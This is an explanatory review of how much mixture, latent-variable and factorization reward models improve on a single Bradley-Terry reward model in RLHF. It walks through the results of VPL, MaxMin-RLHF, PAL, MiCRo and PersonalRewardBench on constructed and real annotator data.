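# How much mixture and latent-variable reward models improve on a single reward model

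## The models compared and how a gain is measured

A reward model scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to align a language model's behaviour with human judgement. They usually fit one reward model to everyone's judgements. But people disagree about what makes a good answer (one reader wants detail, another wants two lines), and a single score per response cannot express that. Some researchers have therefore built reward models that score the same response differently for different people, though they disagree about how much this helps.

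### From preference pairs to a policy

The data for a reward model consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses to it, and an annotator, the person who does the labelling, marks the better response. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect labels, and fit a reward model $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response. Last, they train the language model, now called the policy, to maximise

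$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from the fine-tuned starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

A reward model can also steer a policy without further training. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses N = 8.

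A method can learn different rewards for different people and still train one policy for all of them. Chakraborty's team learn one reward function per group, then train the shared policy, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently fares worst.

### The single reward model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

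$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The predicted probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on how much higher its reward is. The probability is 50% for a gap of zero, 73% for a gap of one and 88% for a gap of two. Developers fit $r$ by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all labelled pairs, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the probability formula a useful approximation that often works well.

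*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula follows from assuming that each response has a fixed underlying reward and that random noise with a Gumbel distribution affects each judgement. The formula can therefore represent disagreement only as noise. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer $y_1$ and 40% always prefer $y_2$. A model fitted to the pooled labels learns a reward gap of about 0.4, the same gap it would learn if every annotator chose $y_1$ 60% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the general result that the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels.

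Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when the population is a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error, however flexible its reward function. The lower bound on this error rises with the variance between the groups. The bound is on cross-entropy loss and does not convert directly into points of accuracy.

### Mixture and latent-variable reward models

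A mixture reward model has several reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, each with a share $\eta_k$ of the population. Write $D_a$ for the set of labels from annotator $a$. The likelihood of all the labels is

$$\prod_{a}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\prod_{i\in D_a}\sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+)-r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The inner product covers all of one annotator's labels, so evidence about that annotator accumulates. Suppose $r_1$ gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and $r_2$ gives each 0.3. Starting from even odds, the probability that the annotator belongs with $r_1$ is 70% after one label and 97% after four.

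Chakraborty's team fit a simplified version of this likelihood by alternating two steps. They assign each annotator to the reward function that gives the largest product of probabilities for that annotator's labels, then refit each reward function on its annotators' labels. They repeat this until the groups stop changing.

The method works because it groups labels by annotator. If 60% of labels on a pair favour $y_1$, the annotators may form two groups with fixed preferences, or each annotator may waver, and the pooled count is the same in both cases. The difference appears only when the same people agree with each other across many pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone do not identify the hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Several labels from one known person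 supply some of the same information about which preferences go together. Shen and colleagues instead use a mixture that ignores who gave each label and lets the weights depend on the prompt. A second stage then adjusts the weights with extra context, such as a user's instructions.

A latent-variable reward model replaces the list of groups with a continuous description of each person. Its reward is $r(x, y, z)$, where $z$ is a hidden vector that a second network, the encoder, infers from a few of the annotator's labelled comparisons, known as context labels. The best-known example is Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A language model first turns each context pair into a list of numbers. The encoder combines these into a probability distribution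 $q(z\mid C_a)$, with $C_a$ standing for the context labels of annotator $a$. The reward network then takes a sample of $z$ together with the new response and returns a score. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_a)}\Big[\sum_{i\in D_a}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+,z)-r(x_i,y_i^-,z)\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C_a)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over annotators. The first part is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with $z$ added. The second (its $\beta$ is a separate setting from the one in policy training) penalises any distribution of $z$ that strays from a standard bell curve $p(z)$, which discourages overfitting. Under a strong reward network the vector can end up carrying no information about the annotator, and the model then acts as a single reward model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,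 identified this failure, posterior collapse, in VPL. When the vector does carry information, developers can feed it to the policy as well, so that the same prompt yields different responses for different people.

Reward factorization represents each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, and lies between the mixture model and the latent-vector model.

### Accuracy, win rate and who is in the test

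Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. Random guessing would score 50%. A gain is the personalised model's accuracy minus the single reward model's accuracy on the same comparisons, in percentage points.

The measured gain depends on whether the test comparisons come from seen or unseen annotators. Seen annotators contributed labels to the training data. Unseen annotators appear only at test time, so the model has to infer their preferences from their context labels. In the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, a simulated dataset, Lee and colleagues found that a factorization method named PReF scored 94.4% on seen users, about four points above the single reward model's 90.3%. On unseen users PReF scored 81.1%, about nine points below the single model's 90.5%.

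The usual measure for policies is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge, often a language model, prefers one system's response to another's. The opponent varies between studies. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their policies with the untuned base model on 50 prompts. Lee's group gave GPT-5.1 a profile of the user and had it compare each method's best-of-8 choice with the single reward model's choice. A win rate of 55% is a gain over the single reward model only when the opponent uses that model, as in the second comparison.

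### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten annotators, six in group A and four in group B, each label the same ten pairs of responses, giving 100 labels. Everyone agrees on six of the pairs. On the other four, the contested pairs, everyone in group A prefers one response and everyone in group B prefers the other.

A single reward model can match all 60 labels on the agreed pairs. On each contested pair it has to rank the same response higher for everybody. Its best choice is the majority's, which matches 24 of the remaining 40 labels, so its accuracy is 84%. A model with access to each annotator's group matches all 100 labels, a gain of 16 points. If the six agreed pairs are dropped from the test, with the same annotators and models, the single model falls to 60%, the other stays at 100%, and the gain rises to 40 points.

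The size of the gain can depend on which pairs are tested, as it does on the Pets dataset from Poddar's team. The dataset contains two types of simulated user who rank four animals, agree on the best and the worst, and differ only on the middle two. On the full dataset, the single reward model scored 94.9% and VPL scored 100%, a gain of about five points. On only the pairs where the two types disagree, the single model scored 63.3% and VPL again scored 100%, a gain of about 37 points.

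People are also less consistent than the annotators in the example. If each annotator goes against their group's preference on one label in ten, the group-aware model drops to 90% and the single model to about 77%, so the gain shrinks from 16 points to 13. The ceiling on the gain depends on how many pairs people disagree about, how evenly they split, and how consistently they label.

Reaching the ceiling also requires knowing each annotator's group, which a deployed model has to infer. Labels on pairs where both groups agree don't help with this. If two context labels were drawn at random from the ten pairs, a third of annotators would supply no label that reveals their group. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree from another of their datasets, partly to avoid such uninformative context. Removing them makes inference easier and also raises the gain available on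 the test.

### Constructed users and real annotators

Seven datasets recur in this research. In four, the "users" are constructed, and their labels come from a rule, an attribute score, a prompted language model or another reward model. In the other three, real people gave the labels, and the data record who gave each one. Most of the counts for real people come from Lee's team and from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for P-SOUPS.

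| Dataset | Kind | Who or what produced the labels | Labels per person (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Constructed users | A fixed ranking of four animals for each of two user types | 1 to 4 context labels |
| UltraFeedback-P | Constructed users | GPT-4's scores on one attribute per user type, such as helpfulness or honesty | 2 to 8 context labels |
| P-SOUPS | Constructed users | A language model prompted with a stated preference on expertise, informativeness or style | Thousands (53,000 samples, 6 users) |
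| PersonalLLM | Constructed users | A weighted blend of ten existing reward models | 45 in training; 9 context labels for an unseen user |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real annotators | People comparing two summaries of a Reddit post | 100 to 150 in training; over 1,000 more for testing |
| PRISM | Real annotators | Crowdworkers scoring responses in their own conversations | 9 context labels in one study; a median of 22 pairs in another |
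| Chatbot Arena | Real annotators | Users choosing between two unnamed models | 2 or 3 conversations; a median of 7 pairs after filtering |

A constructed user applies the same rule every time, but Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9 on the reliability scale that survey researchers use, where 1 is perfect. The designer of a constructed dataset also decides how many types of user exist and how sharply they differ. Sometimes the design matches the model under test. PersonalLLM, for example, defines each user as a weighted sum of reward functions, which is exactly the form that reward factorization assumes. A large gain on constructed data is good evidence that a method can recover the kind of differences the designer put in. Testing whether people differ in that way, and by that much, requires the real datasets.

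None of these datasets combines many people with many labels each. Reddit TL;DR has many labels per person, but it covers one narrow task and few people. Lee's team used 40 annotators and Dong's team used five. PRISM and Chatbot Arena cover open conversation with hundreds or thousands of people, but each person left only a handful of judgements. Ryan and colleagues note that no large academic dataset yet follows real users over hundreds of conversations.

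Two studies that use the same dataset may still run different tests. PRISM's annotators scored each response from 1 to 100, and researchers turn these scores into pairs in different ways. Lee's group pair the highest-scored response in each interaction with the lowest. Ryan's group take every possible pair, drop those with nearly equal scores, and keep only the pairs on which five language-model judges disagree strongly. Ryan's test is harder by design. Readers can therefore learn little about which model is better by comparing an accuracy of 62% in one study with 58% in another, but they can learn from the gap between two models within one study.

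### Three views of the gain

Poddar and colleagues found a large gain on simulated users who value either helpfulness or honesty, where their latent-variable model beat a single reward model by about 25 points. On data from real people in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, Ryan and colleagues found that a single model fine-tuned on enough data outscored all three of the earlier personalised reward models they tested. Lee and colleagues found a small gain on real people, with their factorization model reaching 61.8% on PRISM against 60.1% for the single reward model.

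## The case for large gains: results on constructed users

When people want different things, a single reward model fitted to their pooled labels learns an average of their preferences, and collecting more labels does not help. Researchers who expect large gains start from this mathematical fact. To measure the effect of this averaging, they construct users with known differences and compare a single model with one that can distinguish between the users. In several of these tests, the second model scores at least 20 points higher.

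### Why a single model learns the average

Take one pair of responses. A share $\eta_u$ of the labels comes from group $u$, whose members choose $y_1$ with probability $p_u$. A single reward model has to predict one probability $q$ for everybody, and its expected loss on the pair is

$$L(q)=-\bar p\log q-(1-\bar p)\log(1-q),\qquad \bar p=\sum_u\eta_u\,p_u$$

This formula depends on the groups only through their weighted average $\bar p$. Setting the derivative, $-\bar p/q+(1-\bar p)/(1-q)$, to zero gives $q=\bar p$. Extra labels help estimate $\bar p$ more precisely, but they don't bring $q$ any closer to what a particular group wants.

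The loss that remains has two parts:

$$L(\bar p)=\sum_u\eta_u\,H(p_u)+\sum_u\eta_u\,\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The entropy $H(p_u)$ reflects how much choices vary within a group, and this loss would remain even if a model were given everyone's group. The second part is the extra loss from pooling the groups, which is zero only if all the groups choose $y_1$ equally often.

Averaging over groups lowers a reward model's accuracy only on pairs where the groups favour different responses, though it can raise the loss on other pairs too. Suppose two groups of equal size choose $y_1$ 90% and 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so a single model is right half the time, while a model given each user's group is right 90% of the time, a gain of 40 points. Now suppose the groups choose $y_1$ 90% and 60% of the time. The average is 75%, and the single model still has a higher loss than the model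 given the groups. But both groups favour $y_1$, so both models rank it first and are equally accurate.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the pooled reward must lie from a group's own. They assume a linear reward, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, in which the feature vector $\psi$ has length at most $D$ and training chooses only the weights $\phi$. They also assume unlimited labels, so that training finds the best weights exactly. Write $\phi^*$ for the weights that fit the pooled labels and $\phi^*_u$ for those that fit group $u$ alone. Then

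$$\|\phi^*-\phi^*_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The number $\epsilon$ measures how far group $u$ is from the rest. The proof takes the two groups whose choice probabilities differ most, $u$ and $j$, and defines $\epsilon$ as the distance between them minus the distance between $j$ and the group next furthest from $j$. If another group is as far from $j$ as $u$ is, $\epsilon$ is zero and the bound is vacuous. Chakraborty's team call $u$ the minority group, but $u$ is defined by its distance from the other groups, so it could be large.

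The proof uses the fact that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a change in the weights changes the predicted probabilities by at most $4D$ times as much. The pooled probabilities are a weighted average of the groups' probabilities, so group $u$'s probabilities differ from them by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. The group's weights must therefore differ from the pooled weights by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)/(4D)$.

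With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, and each group's distance from the pooled probabilities is $\epsilon$ times the other group's share. If one group is ten times as large as the other, the pooled probabilities are $10\epsilon/11$ from the small group and $\epsilon/11$ from the large one.

The distance between two sets of weights does not determine how much accuracy a group loses. Doubling every weight changes $\phi$ a lot but leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged, so a group can have a large mismatch and lose no accuracy.

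A second theorem extends the argument to policies. It compares the reward a group gets from a policy trained on the pooled reward with the most it could get from a policy of its own, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The gap widens as the group becomes more distinctive or smaller, and narrows as the penalty grows, because a heavy penalty keeps every policy close to the starting model. The printed bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, but the derivation squares the mismatch between the weights, so it supports only the smaller $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. The gap still changes in the same directions under the corrected bound, but the bound can't be used to predict a win rate.

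### A growing majority

Experiments in the same paper measured the loss. The first used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A group supplying 80% of the labels preferred whichever review a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and a group supplying the other 20% preferred the shorter one. The policy trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews but ignored length. The policy trained at each step for whichever group was worse off at that step wrote reviews that were both positive and short. One policy could satisfy both groups because a positive review can also be short.

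In the second experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, Chakraborty and colleagues created conflicting preferences by having GPT-4 label pairs of responses under one of two opposed instructions. In the first dataset, one instruction favoured answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other favoured those that only a PhD student in the field could. The second dataset contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and the third contrasted friendly, funny answers with unfriendly ones. Each instruction had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

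The team fitted two reward models by alternately grouping the users and refitting the models. After the fourth round, every user was in the right group. Grouping was about as easy as it can be, because the users in each group were the same language model following the same instruction, and the two instructions were near opposites.

To see what a single reward model loses, the team trained one on the first dataset with different ratios between the groups. The last column below gives their figures reweighted by group size.

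| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean of the two | Mean weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority falls by 28 points, to well below chance. This is the paper's most important result on how a reward model treats minorities.

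The overall change in accuracy depends on how the two groups are averaged. The paper's "total" accuracy, which falls by about 12 points, is the plain mean of the two groups' accuracies, so at 10:1 it gives one minority user as much weight as ten majority users. When the groups are weighted by size, accuracy dips at 2:1 and then recovers to where it started, because the single model serves each minority user worse as the majority grows, but minority users also become a smaller share of users. The plain mean is suitable for assessing fairness between groups, but pairwise accuracy over the whole population requires the weighted mean.

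The table covers only the single model, so the gains from a mixture given here are estimates. The majority's accuracy of about 72% is roughly what a model achieves when nearly all its labels come from one group. If a mixture model reached that accuracy for both groups, the minority at 10:1 would gain about 30 points, and the average gain across the population would be a little under three points. At 1:1, the average gain would be about three points.

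A three-point gain is surprisingly small for groups with opposite instructions. If both groups labelled the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them. Where they disagreed, the single model was right for one group and wrong for the other, which is 50% accuracy, so it needed that much agreement to average 68.6% overall. GPT-4 apparently rated some answers better for both the child and the PhD student.

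### One policy for two groups

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the base model's on 50 prompts, once under each instruction. The table gives the win rates for MaxMin, their policy trained on the mixture, and for two policies trained on single reward models. In the 10:1 row, the expert, informative and unfriendly groups are the minorities.

| Policy | Easy | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
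|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin beats the policy trained on lopsided data by 10 to 15 points for the minority groups and by 2.4 points or less for the majority groups. But MaxMin's reward models were trained on data from an even split of users, so the two policies differ in data as well as method. The policy trained on balanced data is a fairer comparison. MaxMin beats it by 4.8 points on the first dataset, 1.4 on the second and 2.4 on the third, averaged over the two groups.

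With only fifty prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about seven points, which is too large to measure leads of that size. MaxMin is ahead in all six columns, which makes a small real gain plausible, though the columns aren't independent because they share prompts and each policy appears in two of them. Much of the improvement came from balancing the labels. For the three minority groups, moving from 10:1 to 1:1 raised the single model's win rate by seven or eight points.

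MaxMin is also at a disadvantage to personalised policies because it produces one policy for everybody, and no single answer can be both easy enough for a child and too hard for anyone without a doctorate. A method that infers who is asking can give each person a different answer.

### Users who disagree on every pair

The results most favourable to large gains come from Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a latent-variable model from Poddar and colleagues. They constructed users from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 response pairs with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each user is assigned one of these attributes and always picks the response that scores higher on it.

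In the version with two types of user, one type values helpfulness and the other honesty. The team removed every pair on which the two types agree or one is indifferent, which left about 4,000 pairs. In the version with four types, one for each attribute, they removed only the pairs on which all four agree and, from each user's data, the pairs on which that user is indifferent. This left about 7,500 pairs per user.

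| Users | Base model | Single reward model | Distributional model | VPL | Gain of VPL over single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% | 24.9 points |
| Two types | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% | 29.2 points |
| Four types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% | 8.0 points |

The GPT-2 figures are means of three training runs, and the Llama figures come from one run. The distributional model is an earlier method that predicts how widely rewards vary across the population but does not infer where a given person falls. It does no better than the single model here, so the gain comes from inferring what each user values rather than from representing disagreement alone.

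The filter explains why the single model is at chance with two types. The two types disagree on every remaining pair, so no architecture, training data or tuning could lift a single model above 50% on a balanced test of this kind. VPL's own accuracy is therefore the informative number.

With two types of user, VPL came within a few points of the accuracy a reward model achieves when it has only one type to learn. For comparison, Poddar and colleagues trained both models on one user who values only honesty, which left nothing to personalise. The single reward model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. These results also suggest that the latent vector does not reduce accuracy when all users agree.

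With four types, VPL performs well below that level. Context labels help less because two or three types may answer the same question the same way, so the labels may not show which of those types a user belongs to. The single model can now beat chance by predicting the majority answer on pairs where only one type disagrees.

If the 4,000 contested pairs came from all 64,000 in UltraFeedback, they make up one pair in sixteen. If two-type personalisation gained 25 points on those pairs and none elsewhere, the overall gain would be about 1.6 points. It would be larger if ties were left out, since no method can be right or wrong about a tie. The reward model has learned the difference between the two types of user very well, but that difference seldom decides which response they prefer.

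Inferring a user's type is even easier in the team's Pets dataset. Its two types of user differ only in whether they prefer cats or dogs, and every context label compares a cat with a dog, so one label is enough to identify the type. VPL's perfect score there shows that the method works when every comparison is informative.

Poddar and colleagues also simulated users who answer the context questions carelessly by flipping a share of the context labels at test time, leaving the training data clean. VPL still beat the earlier methods with a quarter of the labels flipped, and longer contexts made it more robust. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information and VPL matched the single model. A person whose standards change from one topic to the next would be harder to model than one who makes random mistakes.

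VPL can also fail with perfectly consistent users, through the posterior collapse that Kim and Kim later found.

### Policies in simulated robots

The same paper tests policies directly, though with robots instead of text. In one task, users want a point moving through a maze to reach a goal in their favourite colour. In other tasks, a robot arm places a box at one of two spots on a table, a household robot puts a bowl in one of five places, and a robot tidies kitchen objects either by material or by function.

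Conflicting preferences hurt a single reward model more in these tasks than in most language tasks. In language data, a single model usually fits the majority's preferences, so it at least serves those users. In the maze, a single model trained on users with two different goals averaged their rewards, and the resulting policy went to a wrong goal that suited none of them. Policies trained with VPL succeeded more often than the alternatives across these tasks, and in the maze they came close to a policy that was given each user's true goal. VPL still did better than the alternatives with ten maze goals and with 100 users in the bowl task.

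Getting from an accurate reward model to a good policy took an extra step. A preference label reveals only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit the label exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. The learned rewards therefore had very different scales for different users, and a policy trained on all of them at once learned badly. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data:

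$$\tilde r(s,z)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[P(s\succ s'\mid z)\big]$$

This value lies between 0 and 1 for every user. The change raised success rates in the maze, even though the underlying preference predictions were the same. Evidently, two reward models with equal accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

The team also used the encoder's uncertainty about a user to choose the questions whose answers would reveal most about the hidden vector. This gave the same performance with half as many questions per user.

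### Prototypes, personas and colour filters

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, revived an idea from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. In his ideal point model of 1950, each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers whichever option lies nearer to it. PAL places responses in such a space with a learned function $f$ and gives annotator $a$ the preference probability

$$P_a(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=h\big(\|f(x,y_2)-f(c_a)\|^2-\|f(x,y_1)-f(c_a)\|^2\big),\qquad c_a=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ak}\,p_k$$

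where $h$ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. The annotator's ideal point $c_a$ is a blend of $K$ prototypes $p_k$ that everybody shares, with weights $w_{ak}$ that are never negative and add up to one. For a new annotator the prototypes and $f$ stay fixed, and only the $K$ weights need fitting. With one prototype, PAL is a single reward model.

A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures closeness by an inner product. Each annotator's reward is then a weighted sum of $K$ shared reward functions, so this version is a form of reward factorization. Both versions are small networks on top of embeddings from an existing model, and each experiment can run on a single consumer graphics card.

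In the simplest simulations, Chen and colleagues drew random points as items and random blends of two to four prototypes as users, and labelled each pair without noise. Using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by about 7 points. But when each user supplied only a few labels, the extra prototypes could reduce accuracy, because many different sets of weights fit those labels equally well and the model may learn the wrong one.

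The finding matters for real data because the simulations used 20 to 1,000 labels per user, while the typical person in Chatbot Arena or PRISM provided about 20 or fewer.

The team's second test used a collection of statements that people with a given interest would or would not agree with. Each constructed user was interested in one subject, such as art, mathematics or music, and answered yes or no based on that interest. With 10,000 users per interest and up to 1,000 answers per user, accuracy rose towards 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of interests. With more prototypes, new users had to answer more questions before the model could place them.

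The largest PAL gain comes from Pick-a-Filter, a modified version of images from Pick-a-Pic, where real people had chosen between two AI-generated pictures. Chen and colleagues split 234 of these people into two equal groups and assigned one a preference for cold colours and the other a preference for warm colours. In half of the altered pairs, they tinted the picture the person had chosen with the group's preferred colour, and in the other half they tinted the rejected picture with the other colour.

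With every pair altered, PAL scored 95.2% and the single model 75.4%, a gain of about 20 points. Most of this gain comes from how the dataset was constructed. If one picture has a blue tint, users who prefer cold colours choose it and users who prefer warm colours reject it. These preferences roughly cancel out in a model that doesn't distinguish the groups, so it has to rely on the picture's other qualities. A model that does distinguish them can predict every choice from the tint. The test users had also contributed labels to the training data.

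PAL also scored above the baseline, a general image-and-text model, on pairs that the team had left unaltered, so it had learned something about the people's original preferences as well as the tint.

### One head for each criterion

Shen and colleagues tested their mixture model, MiCRo, on data closer to ordinary language data. They used two datasets that rate responses on several criteria. HelpSteer2 has five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. RPR has nine, including scientific rigour, factual accuracy, storytelling and humour, and each of its pairs comes with a sentence stating what the user wants. They made a set of preference pairs for each criterion and mixed the sets together. They also removed from the training data any pair that all the criteria rank the same way.

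They then froze an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and trained either one or several scoring layers ("heads") on top. In the first stage, the mixture received no information about which criterion produced a label, but its heads still specialised. The best head for each criterion averaged 92.1% accuracy on RPR, against 65.9% for the single head, and 81.1% against 76.3% on HelpSteer2. Choosing the best head by its test score overstates the mixture's advantage, since in use someone would have to choose the head in advance.

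The second stage uses a router, a small network that takes the stated criterion as input and sets the weight of each head. It needs about 50 labelled pairs per criterion.

| Training data | Test data | Single head | MiCRo with router | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% | 16.2 points |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% | 2.0 points |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% | 3.8 points |
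| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% | 1.0 point |

On the same RPR test, the gain is 16 points in one row and one point in another. Almost all of the difference comes from the single head, whose score varied with its training data. When trained on the mixed RPR labels, it did well on humour and storytelling but scored 33% on scientific rigour and 42% on factual accuracy, both below chance. The labels for creative criteria had lowered its accuracy on the factual ones. When trained on preference-700K, a large general collection of preference data, the same design scored about 92% on both factual criteria and 80% overall.

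So the single head improved by 14 points when Shen and colleagues stopped training it on an artificial blend of nine contradictory standards. The 16-point gain does measure how such a blend affects a single model, but it doesn't show whether real annotators resemble the blend. MiCRo had only a small advantage over a single head trained on ordinary data.

The comparison is also uneven because the router gets the user's stated criterion, while the single head gets only the prompt and the responses. A single model given the same criterion might close part of the gap. MiCRo's result is therefore weaker evidence about hidden differences between people than VPL's, where the model had to infer the user's values from a few choices.

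The pattern was the same with a larger base model. With 8 billion parameters, the gain was 22 points on RPR and under one point on HelpSteer2.

### From constructed users to people

Tests on constructed users show that mixture and latent-variable models can find differences between users from ordinary preference labels, without anyone naming the differences first. The gain over a single reward model is large when those differences determine the preferred response in many pairs. The tests leave open whether real people differ in the ways the designers chose, and how many of their choices those differences affect.

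In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, a paper on robots that learn from several people, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) warn against assuming that each person has one fixed reward function. For example, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Their mixture model therefore treats each answer as coming from an unknown reward function, regardless of who gave it. Because the model does not use information about which answers came from the same person, the method asks people to rank longer lists instead of comparing two options.

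Their guarantee shows how demanding this is. With rankings of $K$ options, the data identify a mixture of $M$ reward functions whenever

$$M\le\Big\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\Big\rfloor!$$

apart from exceptional cases. Two reward functions need rankings of six options, and up to six need rankings of eight. (The condition is sufficient, so shorter rankings may sometimes do.) Myers and colleagues tried the method in a simulated lunar lander and with a real robot arm placing objects on shelves, including studies with human users whose preferences differed. It learned the separate reward functions from less data than the methods they adapted for comparison. That is some evidence from people, but on a physical task where the choices were few and easy to tell apart.

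Mixtures also have difficulty with people who fit none of the groups. Chen and colleagues point out that PAL can represent only blends of the prototypes it has learned, so it will fail on a new user whose tastes lie outside those blends. In a constructed dataset, new users are generated the same way as the old ones, so this problem seldom arises.

Supporters of large gains attribute the smaller gains found in real data to a lack of disagreement in that data. Chen and colleagues built Pick-a-Filter because people in the original image dataset agreed too often to test their method, and they blame the way researchers collect labels. Instructions tell annotators what to value, and some projects keep only annotators who agree with the researchers. On the Reddit summaries, where the researchers dismissed workers who fell short of their standards, extra prototypes added less than half a point. Poddar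 and colleagues made their own datasets because, they say, no large, realistic collection of diverse preferences existed. If both teams are right, existing data understate how much people differ, and a fair test needs annotators who are free to disagree.

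## The case for the single model: results on real annotators

The people who labelled PRISM and Chatbot Arena come close to the annotators Chen and colleagues asked for. They start their own conversations and judge the answers for themselves, and PRISM focuses especially on values and controversial opinions. Yet on both datasets, a single reward model has outperformed several models built to capture differences between people. In the best-known comparison, it scored 6 to 13 points higher.

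Supporters of the single model can accept that people differ and still explain this. Most people prefer a correct, clear answer to a muddled one, and every annotator's labels help a single model learn such shared standards. A personalised model has to learn them too, but it also has to infer what each person likes from a handful of labels, and wrong guesses make it less accurate. If 70% of people prefer the same response in each contested pair, always predicting the majority's choice is right 70% of the time. A personalised model has to predict each person's choice more accurately than that to do better, and it may have only five noisy labels from each person.

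### How PersonalRewardBench works

Ryan and colleagues made the comparison on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they built from the labels of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. They applied three filters to find pairs on which personal taste matters.

The first filter kept only people with at least five preference pairs, since fewer would not provide enough labels both to learn from and to test on. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove requests whose answers reasonable people could not disagree about, such as sorting a list of numbers. Its verdicts were 83% accurate against labels the team had written by hand. For the third, five language models each picked the better response in every remaining pair, once with the responses in each order. The team dropped the pairs on which all five agreed, because the right choice was too obvious or the user had probably made a mistake.

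| Data left after each step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| At least five pairs per person | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Language-model judges not unanimous | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

(The paper gives the final number of PRISM users as 720 in some places and 723 in others.)

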